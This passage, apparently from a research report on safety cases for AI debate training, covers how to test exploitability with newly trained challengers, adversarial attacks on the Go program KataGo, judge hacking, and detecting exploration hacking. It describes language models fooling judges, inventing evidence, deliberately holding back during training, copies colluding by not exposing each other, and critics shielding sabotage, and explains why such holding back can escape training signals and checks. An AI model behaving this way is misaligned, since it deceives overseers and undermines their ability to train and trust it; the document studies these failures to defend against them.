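Buhl and colleagues suggest something similar for debate. After the main training, Buhl and colleagues would train the critic further while the proposer's policy stays fixed. If the proposer's reward does not fall much, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. They do not propose reporting the result as an exploitability score, but the fall in reward is an estimate of the critic's gap. A full test would have these steps:

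1. Freeze the proposer that the developer intends to deploy. Keep the judge, the question distribution and the rules of the debate the same.
2. Train a new critic, the challenger, to win against it. The challenger needs its own weights, even if one model played both roles in the original training.
3. Repeat the training from several starting points, with several random seeds and different amounts of compute.
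4. Choose the best challenger on one set of held-out questions, and measure its gain over the original critic on another.
5. Plot the gain against the compute used to train the challengers.
6. Include questions whose answers people or programs can check, and record whether each challenger wins against correct or incorrect answers.
7. Freeze the original critic and repeat the process with new proposers.

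If the developer can run only one half of the test, it should usually choose the half that trains new critics. The Google DeepMind team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* says the proposer's first answer, the only part of the debate kept at deployment, should face the strongest critiques the team can find during training. An equilibrium claim still requires the other half, because even if no critic can improve against the proposer, the proposer might be able to earn more reward by changing its strategy.

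In prover-estimator debate, the estimator should be tested first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge success by the prover's average reward, which is a reliable test only if the estimator is strong. Training new estimators against the frozen prover shows whether a better one would lower that reward below the threshold for success.

A challenger for a board game can start with random weights, but a language model with random weights can't write a sentence. A "fresh" debater therefore has to start from a model that has not yet had debate training. If the frozen player was trained from the same base model, the two may share blind spots, so at least one challenger should come from a different model family.

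The developer should also continue training the original critic, because it already knows how to debate. If it quickly improves against the frozen proposer, the original training had not converged. If it doesn't improve, the result is harder to interpret, because Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that a critic previously trained to hold back on one topic learned to catch a frozen liar's lies on that topic much more slowly than a fresh critic did.

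The challenger has to follow the original rules. If critics were limited to 150 words, a 400-word critique that wins more often does not count towards the gap. That result may still be worth reporting separately, since it suggests that a flaw is going unnoticed because of the word limit. Developers can give a challenger extra information during training, such as many samples of the frozen player's answers, as long as the finished challenger doesn't need information the rules would withhold.

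The developer should choose the best challenger on one set of questions and measure its gain on another, because win rates are noisy and picking the highest of many exaggerates the gain. With 1,000 debates per challenger and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 0.016. If a developer trains 20 challengers that are no better than the original critic, the one with the highest measured win rate will still appear to gain about 0.03 on average.

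**Compute.** Exploitability alone does not show how hard a weakness is to find. As Timbers and colleagues note, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The amount of training a challenger needs to win can distinguish the two. For example, challengers trained with 1%, 10% and 100% of a debater's original training compute might gain 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06 against it. The gain is still growing, so the best possible challenger would probably gain more than 0.06. Gains of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.06 would suggest that this type of challenger has already found most of the weaknesses it will find.

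The full test takes a lot of compute. Three starting points, three seeds and two roles already require 18 training runs, whereas the main comparison by Kenton and colleagues used four debate runs.

### A cheaper preliminary test

A developer can get an early estimate without changing any weights. Gould, Martin and colleagues, in their best-of-n study for Arcadia Alignment, sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every pair. To imitate a stronger critic, they shifted probability towards the critiques that lowered the proposer's score most. If a critic draws $n$ critiques at random from a pool of $N$, with replacement, and uses the most damaging, the chance that it uses the critique of rank $r$ is

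$$\left(\frac rN\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

where rank $N$ is the most damaging. With $N=50$ and $n=10$, the most damaging critique gets about 18% of the probability, compared with 2% under random choice. Increasing $n$ puts more pressure on the proposer. The same calculation works for the proposer's solutions, so the developer can strengthen each player separately and see what changes.

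This costs less than training but is still expensive. With up to 20 rebuttals per critique, the procedure takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model per question, and Arcadia Alignment put the cost of those calls at roughly $500. It also treats each question separately, so it can't find a trick that a model would learn by practising on thousands of questions. The set-up also differs from realistic training because the debaters had no hidden reasoning and the judge gave its verdict in a single token.

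The improvement from best-of-n is a lower bound on the critic's gap only if the permitted critics include ones that can test their drafts on a copy of the judge. Otherwise, it is better to treat best-of-n as a way to find weaknesses before doing a training run.

### Why the result is only a lower bound

Let $\hat B$ be the best critic that the search found. Since no critic can push the proposer's reward below the minimum,

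$$V(A,B)-V(A,\hat B)\ \le\ V(A,B)-\min_{B'}V(A,B')=g_B$$

Any challenger's gain is therefore at most the true gap, apart from sampling error. The same is true for new proposers, so the sum of the two measured gains is a lower bound on exploitability. Like cross-play, the test can refute an equilibrium claim but can't confirm it, because confirming it would require an upper bound.

A challenger might gain nothing because the pair is at equilibrium. It might also gain nothing because it has too little compute or, like the chess challenger, wins too rarely to learn. A noisy judge also makes learning harder, as it may have done for the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained with true answers.

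A developer can make a negative result more informative by checking that the search would have found a weakness. It could train a copy of the proposer to make a particular mistake, such as assuming the wrong version of a library, on 5% of questions. After confirming that the judge rules against the copy when someone points out the mistake, it would run the same search against the copy. If the challengers don't learn to point out the mistake, their failure against the real proposer is very weak evidence that it has no weaknesses. If the developer repeats this test with ten different planted weaknesses and the challengers find nine, there is better reason to think that the real proposer has no weakness of similar size and difficulty. The search might still miss weaknesses unlike the planted ones.

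A safety case should therefore list this test among the attempts to refute the equilibrium claim. It should report the measured gains, the number and type of challengers, their compute and the results for planted weaknesses, so that a reviewer can judge how thorough the search was. It should state the result as "Eighteen challengers found an exploitability of at least 0.02", because "Exploitability is 0.02" would present a lower bound as the exact value.

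### Better arguments or judge hacking

A challenger may win because it argues better or because it has found a way to fool the judge. Either way, the gain counts towards the gap, which depends only on reward. If a new critic wins by finding real errors, the original training missed useful criticism, but if it wins by fooling the judge, more training might make the proposer's answers worse.

For questions with known answers, the developer can separate most of the gain. Let $p$ again be the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, and let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts. If a new critic changes the acceptance rates to $a'$ and $b'$, its gain is

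$$p(a-a')+(1-p)(b-b')$$

The first term is the gain from making the judge reject more correct answers, and the second is the gain from making it reject more incorrect ones. In the original payoff example, the critic gains 0.075 by switching to vague attacks. The first term is $0.9\times(0.7-0.6)=0.09$, and the second is $0.1\times(0.35-0.5)=-0.015$. The new critic wins more often against honest answers and catches fewer dishonest ones, so its entire net gain comes from misleading the judge.

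A new proposer can also change how often it is correct. If its accuracy is $p'$, its gain against the frozen critic is

$$(p'-p)(a-b)+p'(a'-a)+(1-p')(b'-b)$$

These terms are the gains from giving more correct answers, defending correct answers better, and making incorrect answers more convincing. Only the last is clearly judge hacking. In the example, the proposer's entire gain of 0.035 comes from the first term.

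The calculation does not detect every trick. A critic might defeat a wrong answer with an invented quotation, as some critics did in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues when the judge was weak. The verdict would be right, but the critic would have learned to make up evidence. People should therefore read a random sample of the debates whose winner changed and check whether the winning claims are true.

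Another useful check is to gradually increase the selection pressure on the proposer and plot its win rate against its accuracy. Arcadia Alignment did this with programming problems. When the proposer faced the judge without a critic, stronger selection raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy, a clear sign of judge hacking.

Without known answers, the developer needs indirect evidence. It could remove the specific claims from a critique but keep the conclusion and confident tone. If the judge is still persuaded about as often, the critic probably gained from its tone. This can test whether the judge verifies the critic's claims, which is a condition from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

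The developer could also ask a second judge to score the same debates. A gain that disappears under the second judge probably came from a weakness of the first, but one that survives is less informative because the same trick may fool both. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against one judge and evaluated them with a separate "gold-standard" judge. Models trained against reasoning judges scored well with the gold-standard judge by learning to produce adversarial outputs. These outputs were also highly effective on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that uses a model as judge. A second judge from a different developer might help, but samples checked by people or programs are better evidence.

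### What researchers report at present

No published experiment on debate training appears to report exploitability, even as a lower bound. Kenton and colleagues came closest by playing neighbouring checkpoints against each other, but they did not train a new opponent against a frozen player under the debate game's own rewards. Guan and Hou list no best-response test among their training metrics.

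*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* scores language models by exploitability in games with a small table of numerical payoffs. The model proposes a strategy for each player, and a program can use the table to calculate the exact best responses, but nobody has such a table for debate.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a different measure for debate and similar methods, called agent score difference, which is how strongly a method favours telling the truth over deception. A simple version for the invented game is the win rate of honest answers minus that of dishonest ones. Against the critic in the original example, the difference is $0.7-0.35=0.35$. At the equilibrium with the misled judge, it is zero, because both kinds of answer win two thirds of the time. A developer who reported only exploitability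 would miss this problem, since exploitability is also zero there.

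## What stronger opponents have revealed

The longest record of training new opponents against a player whose training is finished comes from the board game Go, where researchers began attacking a superhuman program in 2022. There are two smaller studies of debate, in which researchers varied how strongly each player selected its best moves.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak players

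KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. It learned by self-play, and by 2022 its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one GPU. Before each move it searches ahead, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how close KataGo had come to one by freezing it and training a challenger to beat it. The challenger started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so they first trained it against an early checkpoint. Once it was winning often enough, they moved it on to later checkpoints and then to versions with more search. This avoids the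 problem Timbers and colleagues had in chess, where the challenger never won by chance and so had nothing to learn from.

The challenger soon learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the challenger was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the challenger then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the search against the patched program and found a new challenger that lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

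Both challengers play Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. But the one that captures rings won 97.3% of its games against the original KataGo program when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. If both sides play each colour equally often, perfect play wins half the games, so KataGo's win rate fell short of perfect play by at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. More search helped only a little. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

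The challenger could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but the attack also works without that access. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The challenger's win rate then fell to zero, measured over 50 games at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the challenger further, and it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits.

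In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one of the other two, they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training a new challenger against the latest KataGo and then KataGo against that challenger. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type was the cause of the weakness. All three defences failed against newly trained challengers.

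The table gives some of the results. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Version of KataGo | Visits | Challenger's win rate | Challenger's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | No search | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | 14% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
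| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The vision transformer lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits, again to a ring attack. The 91% in the table came from a new attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones and could not recapture because of a rule against repeating a position. This happened even though KataGo's network had an input marking the moves this rule forbids.

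The defences did make attacks harder. The challenger that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and more training did not improve it. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, but finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defence.

With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A player that only meets an opponent with its own strength and habits may stop exploring and get stuck in a local equilibrium. They have not shown this, and the weakness could also come from deep learning more generally. But Buhl and colleagues worry about the same failure when they ask whether a local equilibrium is also a global one, and Kenton and colleagues also used self-play, training a single model to argue both sides of a debate.

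Later work has looked for attacks that need less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that the Go attack and the method of Timbers and colleagues both need reinforcement learning and compute-intensive search. It presents MADRID, which involves no training and searches for a varied set of situations in which a policy does badly. A similar search over questions and opening arguments might be a low-compute first test for debaters.

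### What the Go results mean for a safety case

A developer with only KataGo's training record would have seen that the program kept improving against earlier versions of itself and could beat professionals, but neither fact would have shown that its exploitability was low. The nine-round experiment shows this even more clearly. Each new defender generally beat the challengers from all earlier rounds, which is what good cross-play results look like, but a new challenger still beat the last defender.

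Wang and colleagues also know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they did, even though people had played and studied with KataGo since 2019.

The experiment also shows that a failed attack can make a defender look more secure than it is. In rounds five, six and eight, the new challenger did fairly badly, and a developer who stopped there might have declared success. But the final challenger beat all of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defenders had been no more secure than the last one and that the earlier challengers had got stuck in training.

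Two details of the method are worth copying. A debate challenger that never wins could first train against an early checkpoint of the proposer, which is another reason to save checkpoints. And when a challenger finds a trick, the developer should block it and search again, because an easy trick can hide a deeper weakness. The final search has to target the version that will be deployed, because Wang and colleagues found that an attack trained on one KataGo checkpoint often failed against a much earlier or later one.

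The rules of Go determine the winner exactly, so every win for the challenger is a real loss for KataGo. In debate, a judge decides the winner and can be fooled. A new critic that won 97% of its debates would therefore reveal much less about the proposer, because the proposer might be wrong most of the time or the critic might have learned to fool the judge.

The order of play matters too. The Go challenger wins by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges. A critic that speaks once, after the proposer has answered, can only point out errors already in the answer or mislead the judge. The closer parallel is a new proposer that writes a kind of answer the trained critic has never seen, with flaws that the critic overlooks. Buhl and colleagues want training to continue during deployment, and the proposer could drift towards such answers. A developer that follows this plan should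 also test the critic against new proposers, even though it deploys only the proposer.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because a Go program should have been easy to defend. KataGo is far better than any human, and an attacker has few possible moves each turn. Debaters can write almost anything, so it would be surprising if they were harder to exploit than KataGo after similar training.

### Choosing among 50 answers and 50 critiques

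The study by Arcadia Alignment is the most direct evidence on how a stronger critic affects debate between language models. It used 28 questions from three sets: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The main debating model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B. To leave room for improvement, the study included only questions that Sonnet answered correctly in more than 5% and at most 60% of attempts.

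A solution's score is a weighted average, across its 50 critiques, of the judge's estimated probability that it is correct. A stronger imagined critic gives more weight to the damaging critiques. The procedure then shifts weight to the solutions with the highest scores, and the proposer's accuracy is the share of the final weight on correct solutions. A rebuttal adds another round of weighting within the weighting of critiques.

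In the following invented example, each of three solutions faces three critiques, and the numbers are the judge's estimates that the solution is correct.

| Solution | After each critique | Ordinary critic (average) | Strongest critic (lowest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, with an obvious flaw | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, with a hidden flaw | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 |

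If the proposer can choose only between the correct solution and the one with the obvious flaw, it chooses correctly with either critic. The stronger critic lowers the scores, but it changes the choice only if the solution with the hidden flaw is available, because just one critique in three finds that flaw.

When the proposer faced the judge alone, stronger selection raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the visual puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding an ordinary critic helped by counteracting judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

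These gains could have come from the extra text alone, so the researchers also gave a lone proposer enough extra thinking tokens to match the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

Strengthening either the critic or the rebuttal made no detectable difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three sets. The results were similar for other debaters and judges, and for 30 questions chosen at random from those the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

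In the study, a critic that won more often did not noticeably improve the accuracy of the proposer's answers. This null result doesn't show that the ordinary critic was close to a best response, because accuracy is a different quantity from the critic's gap, and choosing the most damaging critiques lowers the proposer's win rate almost by definition.

### Why Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive

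The estimate is noisy for strong imagined critics, the case that matters most, because most of the weight falls on a few of the 50 critiques. A weak imagined critic barely changes the ranking of the solutions. On the programming problems with rebuttals, strengthening the critic seemed to help slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether the effect was real.

The researchers also suspect that the questions were too easy or the pressure on the proposer too low. Accuracy was still rising or already near its ceiling when the proposer faced an ordinary critic. A stronger critic may help only once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary one.

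Their critics also had no hidden reasoning, so they had to look for flaws in front of the judge. Critics often announced several flaws and retracted them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

The effect also varied between questions, which the average does not show. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, mostly by finding an input that made the program fail. On another problem, no critic found such an input, and a stronger critic lowered the proposer's accuracy.

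One of the published successes shows why people should check the winning arguments. The problem was to find how many random steps a walker needs on average to visit every point of a tree, and the proposer's formula was wrong. A weak critique tested the formula on several small trees, wrongly found it correct for all of them, and left the judge's estimate at 0.59. According to a stronger critique, which tested a tree with two branches of length one, the true answer was 4 and the formula gave 6. That critique lowered the judge's estimate to zero.

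The true answer is 5. The first step reaches one end of the tree, and each later pair of steps has a 50% chance of reaching the other end. This takes two pairs on average, so the expected total is $1+2\times2=5$. The critique had found a real counterexample but got the number wrong, and the judge was completely convinced. Selecting critiques by how much they damage the judge's estimate favours those that sound conclusive, whether or not their arithmetic is right.

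A follow-up comment on the study separates two effects of drawing more critiques. Averaging over several ordinary critiques gives a steadier score for each solution, and picking the most damaging one adds adversarial pressure. Averaging had a large effect, while adversarial selection had very little except on programming problems with rebuttals. A developer testing a stronger critic should therefore compare it with the average of an equal number of ordinary critiques, to avoid crediting the critic's skill with an improvement that may have come from averaging.

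### Perfect players and a judge that sees four squares

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports an image experiment that suggests the same thing. It builds on the digit experiment in the 2018 debate paper. The researchers divided each image into 36 squares, and the judge saw only four. One player named what the image showed and revealed squares to support its claim. In the debate version, a critic chose half of the revealed squares to try to lower the judge's confidence in that claim.

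The players were programs that calculated their best moves exactly. The researchers weakened them by making them choose at random from a top fraction of their moves. A fraction that included every move gave random play, and the smallest fraction gave perfect play.

The researchers trained the judge on randomly chosen squares and then froze it. As a lone player grew stronger, the judge named the true class less often on all six versions of the image sets. Its accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points between random and perfect play, because the player got better at finding rare combinations of squares that fooled it. With a critic, accuracy under perfect play was between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher than under random play. Making only the critic stronger also helped slightly on nearly all the image sets.

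At full strength, debate beat the lone player by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But a lone player making random moves did almost as well as debate at its best. Its claim amounts to the judge's average verdict over all 58,905 possible choices of four squares. Debate between equally strong players never beat this average by more than 2.9 points. The paper concludes that the critic acted mostly as a regulariser, keeping the other player away from extreme choices that exploit the judge. The critic added little information beyond what the judge could have obtained by averaging.

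When they then trained the judge on the evidence the players actually chose, it became harder to fool and debate's advantage disappeared. On handwritten digits, with a judge that saw the first player's claim, the lone player named the right digit 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the best version of debate.

A regularising critic is useful because judge hacking is the main danger in this kind of training. But the theorems about debate describe a different effect, in which the critic leads a limited judge to a flaw the judge could not have found alone. If accuracy holds up under debate, a developer still can't assume that the critic is finding flaws. Comparing debate with a judge whose verdict is averaged over many samples would help show whether the critic is doing so.

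The frozen-judge experiment also removes the training gap, because at full strength both players respond perfectly to each other and exploitability is zero. Accuracy still stayed far below that of a classifier that sees the whole image. The errors came from the judge and the rules of the game, so further training could not have removed them.

The experiment is a limited model of debate because the players could only reveal squares, not argue. Random squares also tend to point to the right answer, while random samples of other kinds of evidence rarely do. The researchers give the example of a long book, where a few random lines will almost never answer a particular question.

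### What a null result can mean

If a developer strengthens the critic and nothing seems to improve, the trained players may be close to equilibrium, as the developer hopes. But the search for a better critic may also have been too weak, as it was in three of the nine rounds in the Go experiment. The questions may be so easy that an ordinary critic already makes the proposer choose correctly, or the judge may be unable to use better critiques.

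There is evidence that some judges have this last problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings of debater and judge, and the critic made no difference in two of them. In those two, the judge checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken, and reported the critic's opinion instead of testing it. But the critics in these pairings were no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, so the experiment can't show which of the two problems was responsible.

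The developer should first check whether the stronger critic won more debates. If it did and the proposer's accuracy stayed the same, the players were not at equilibrium. In that case, the new critiques either did not change which answers the judge preferred or lowered the scores of right and wrong answers alike. If the critic did not win more often, the search or the judge may be at fault, or the players may really have been at equilibrium.

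The most informative next step is to give the judge critiques that are known to be correct. For a programming problem, a hidden test can supply an input that makes the program fail. For a math problem, an expert can write the critique. Each critique must follow the rules of the debate, including any word limit.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge can't use better critiques | Give the judge correct critiques of wrong answers | The judge still accepts the wrong answers |
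| The search was too weak | Compare the search's critiques with the correct ones | The correct critiques persuade the judge, and the search found nothing as effective |
| The questions were too easy | Use harder questions and select the proposer's answers more strongly, until accuracy against an ordinary critic starts to fall | A stronger critic now improves accuracy |
| The players are near equilibrium | Rule out the other explanations, then train challengers with increasing amounts of compute | The challengers' gains stay close to zero |

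If a correct critique persuades the judge where the trained critic failed, and a model of the permitted size could have written it, the critic has a gap that the search missed. If the judge ignores correct critiques, the players may be at equilibrium, but the game doesn't reward the proposer for being right.

Arcadia Alignment could run this test with little effort on the programming problem where a stronger critic did harm. The critics never found an input that makes that program fail, but the problem's hidden tests contain at least one. Adding that input to the critique would show whether it would have persuaded the judge.

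## Showing that the model is not holding back in training

The explanations considered so far for a null result assume that both players were trying to win, but one of them might have been exploration hacking. This is a form of sandbagging, a broader term for deliberate underperformance, usually on a test. *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the case that matters most for debate, in which a critic almost never makes its most useful criticisms and so gives the judge little help.

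### Why the curves look converged

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model tries. Suppose a critic uses some strategy in a share $p$ of its debates, and the strategy earns $\Delta$ more than its usual play. By always using the strategy, the critic would gain

$$(1-p)\Delta$$

so its gap is at least that large. Now suppose that training changes $p$ by adjusting an internal score $\theta$, with $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The critic's average reward rises with $\theta$ at the rate

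$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,(p\Delta)=p(1-p)\Delta$$

With $\Delta=0.2$, a critic that uses the strategy half the time could gain 0.1, and the slope is 0.05. A critic that uses it once in 10,000 debates could gain almost 0.2, but the slope is only about 0.00002. The second critic could gain about twice as much, but the training signal towards that gain is about 2,500 times weaker. Its reward curve and gradient size would look much as they do at equilibrium, and so would its cross-play results if every saved checkpoint avoids the strategy.

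In a run of 256 steps with 128 debates each, a strategy used once in 10,000 debates would turn up about three times. If the model deliberately used the strategy only once in a billion debates, the strategy would almost certainly not appear in the run.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) describes three reward curves that exploration hacking could produce. If the model avoids every well-rewarded strategy, the curve stays flat and the run appears to have failed. If it avoids only the best strategies, the curve rises and then levels off too low, which a developer could easily mistake for convergence. In the third case, the model earns nearly the maximum reward while avoiding the behaviour the developer wanted. An exploration guarantee would not rule out this case, because the model passes up almost no reward. The equilibrium argument can still hold here only if the claim about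 the game is true.

Debate offers some protection against holding back, because a critic that lets a flaw pass loses reward to the proposer. If the critic ever slips and exposes the flaw, it gains reward immediately. Brown and colleagues, who ran the earlier experiment with a frozen liar, expect the success of exploration hacking in self-play to depend greatly on whether the players ever slip. They also note that two copies of the same model may share goals, which would give each a reason not to expose the other.

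### Unused ability and missing ability

A critic that never learned a strategy can't use it under any prompt, whereas a critic that is holding back can. The formal definition in *Exploration Hacking* rests on this difference. It has two conditions:

- On a non-negligible share of the training questions, the model almost never produces the behaviour that training is meant to reach.
- The model is capable of that behaviour. It produces it when someone rewords the question, or after a small change to its weights.

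Neither condition requires intent, although the term usually implies it. A critic that checks library versions only when the prompt mentions dependencies could meet both conditions out of habit. Jang and colleagues call their two tests of capability possible heuristics and invite improvements. A positive result is therefore evidence that an ability went unused, but a reviewer would need other evidence to establish why.

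The equilibrium claim fails whether the critic misses bugs by accident or on purpose, but the reason affects how much harm the missed bugs could do. UK AISI, the institute behind the 2025 sketch, points out in its research agenda that standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as randomly distributed, while a sufficiently advanced model might control where they fall. A critic with an ordinary blind spot might miss one kind of bug wherever it occurs, but a critic protecting an act of sabotage would miss only the few lines of code that carried it out, and its average reward would hardly change.

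Buhl and colleagues expect that enough training will generally bring the players close to equilibrium, since training rewards good play. Exploration hacking, in which a model avoids good play on purpose, would work against that tendency. This helps explain why it gets so much attention in the sketch.

The Go results count against the hunch that holding back is the main way training fails. KataGo had no motive to hold back, yet it fell almost as far short of perfect play as a program can. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* adds that training makes sandbagging significantly harder for a model. In favour of the hunch, the sketch concerns a system slightly better than people at AI research, which would probably understand its own training far better than KataGo did. Nobody has yet measured how often each kind of failure would occur in such a system.

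### Sampling from a trusted model

Besides training a critic further against the frozen proposer, Buhl and colleagues suggest using best-of-n sampling to get an exploration guarantee. The strength of the evidence from this sampling is easy to calculate.

The developer has a trusted model, perhaps one too weak to plan a deception, write $n$ critiques of each answer, and records how much reward the best one would earn. If the trained critic earns less, it is passing up reward that a weaker model can find. If the trained critic earns more, and keeps doing so as $n$ grows, that is evidence that it is not holding back.

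If the trusted model produces a winning strategy with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| How often the trusted model produces the strategy | Chance of seeing it in 64 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 47% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 6% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | About 30,000 |

If none of the 64 samples contains a better strategy, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the trusted model produces such a strategy less than about 4.6% of the time. This bound is the solution to $(1-p)^{64}=0.05$. If the model produced a better strategy 1% of the time, a set of 64 samples would contain none more often than not.

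Pooling samples across questions limits only the strategy's average rate over all of them. With 64 samples on each of 1,000 questions, that limit falls to about 0.005%. But the strategy may work on only ten of the questions, and the developer usually doesn't know which ten. In that case it has had only 640 chances to appear, and the limit for those ten is about 0.5%.

A noisy judge can also make the trained critic appear to be holding back. If the judge wrongly rewards a worthless critique 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 64 worthless critiques wins is about 73%. The developer should score the winning critique again with fresh verdicts and have people check whether it is true.

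The more serious limitation is that a trusted model can reveal only strategies it is able to find. A trained critic might beat all 64 samples and still be hiding criticisms that only a stronger model could think of. Sampling from the trained critic itself would not solve this problem, because a critic that is holding back could make those criticisms too rare to appear. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat the sampling result as a lower bound on how much exploration the trained model should manage.

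### Predicting the returns to exploration

A developer might instead train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. The sketch doesn't say how, but one could collect training data by pausing many runs at different points, continuing each with much more exploration, and recording the extra reward. The predictor would learn to estimate that extra reward from the state of the run when it was paused.

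A prediction close to zero would be evidence for the equilibrium claim if the predictor had been accurate on runs it had not seen, with a typical error smaller than the gap the claim allows. For example, a predictor that is usually wrong by 0.05 can't support a claim that the gap is at most 0.01.

The predictor's weak point is its training data. If every run in the data came from a model that was not holding back, the predictor may learn that a flat curve means there is nothing left to find. It would then approve the runs that the developer is worried about. The data should include models built to hold back, but a new model might hold back in a way that none of them did.

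Redwood Research suggests simpler signs to look for. A developer could compare one model's results on similar tasks, or compare results across models of increasing size. If performance rises with size and then falls, the larger models may be holding back. The developer could also change a detail that should not matter, such as whether the prompt describes a project as safety research, and see whether performance changes greatly. These comparisons can raise suspicion, but they would not detect a model that held back equally on all the tasks.

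### Looking inside the network

Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that guaranteeing the model is not holding back will require new methods that use the model's internals. One candidate is a formal heuristic explanation, which is like a proof about how a network behaves but provides a reasoned estimate instead of certainty. The developer would use it to estimate whether training converged because the players reached equilibrium or because they failed to explore.

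For example, the explanation might show that a critic rarely asks about versions because nothing in the network connects a version mismatch with a wrong output, which would suggest that the critic lacks the ability. If the network detects the mismatch but another part of it suppresses the question, that would suggest holding back. The evidence would favour equilibrium if the explanation showed that the critic rarely asks because asking has a low expected reward. An incomplete explanation could omit the suppressing part and seem just as convincing. UK AISI considers it unclear whether interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, will scale to a sufficient understanding of advanced models.

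The other proposal comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relates a model's behaviour to the shape of its loss around the trained weights. Its susceptibilities measure how strongly behaviour would respond to a small change in the training data. Let $h$ be the share of some new kind of data mixed into the training set, and let $\mathbb{E}_h[R]$ be the average reward over nearby weights that fit the mixture well. The susceptibility of the reward is

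$$\chi=\left.\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[R]\right|_{h=0}$$

If $\chi$ is 5 for debates about software versions, adding 1% of such debates should raise the reward by about 0.05. Buhl and colleagues would take such an outsized effect as a sign of exploration hacking. Values of $\chi$ near zero for every relevant kind of data would support the equilibrium claim.

A large value could also come from an honest model that had seen too few such debates and would learn quickly. A small value could be falsely reassuring, because a derivative describes only small changes and the model might need a larger push before it used the hidden strategy. The developer also has to think of the right kind of data to add. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, hoped to show that apparently converged performance is robust to perturbing the weights in well-chosen directions, but said researchers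 were "pretty far from such results".

Jang and colleagues tested a much cruder version by adding random noise to the weights of models they had built to hold back. More noise steadily lowered a model's accuracy on tasks where it was not holding back, but on tasks where it was, moderate noise raised accuracy before stronger noise destroyed it. Such a rise would be a useful warning sign. Its absence would be weaker evidence that a model is not holding back, since Redwood Research reported in 2025 that a similar technique had not helped in earlier work. Jang and colleagues also say that narrow fine-tuning made their models susceptible to this kind of noise.

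### Models built to hold back

Researchers can test countermeasures on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a bad behaviour. Because the researchers know what such a model can do, they can measure how much of its hidden ability a method recovers. Buhl and colleagues would count it in favour of a safety case if techniques that force exploration worked reliably on these models, because exploration hacking would then be less likely in the system being assessed.

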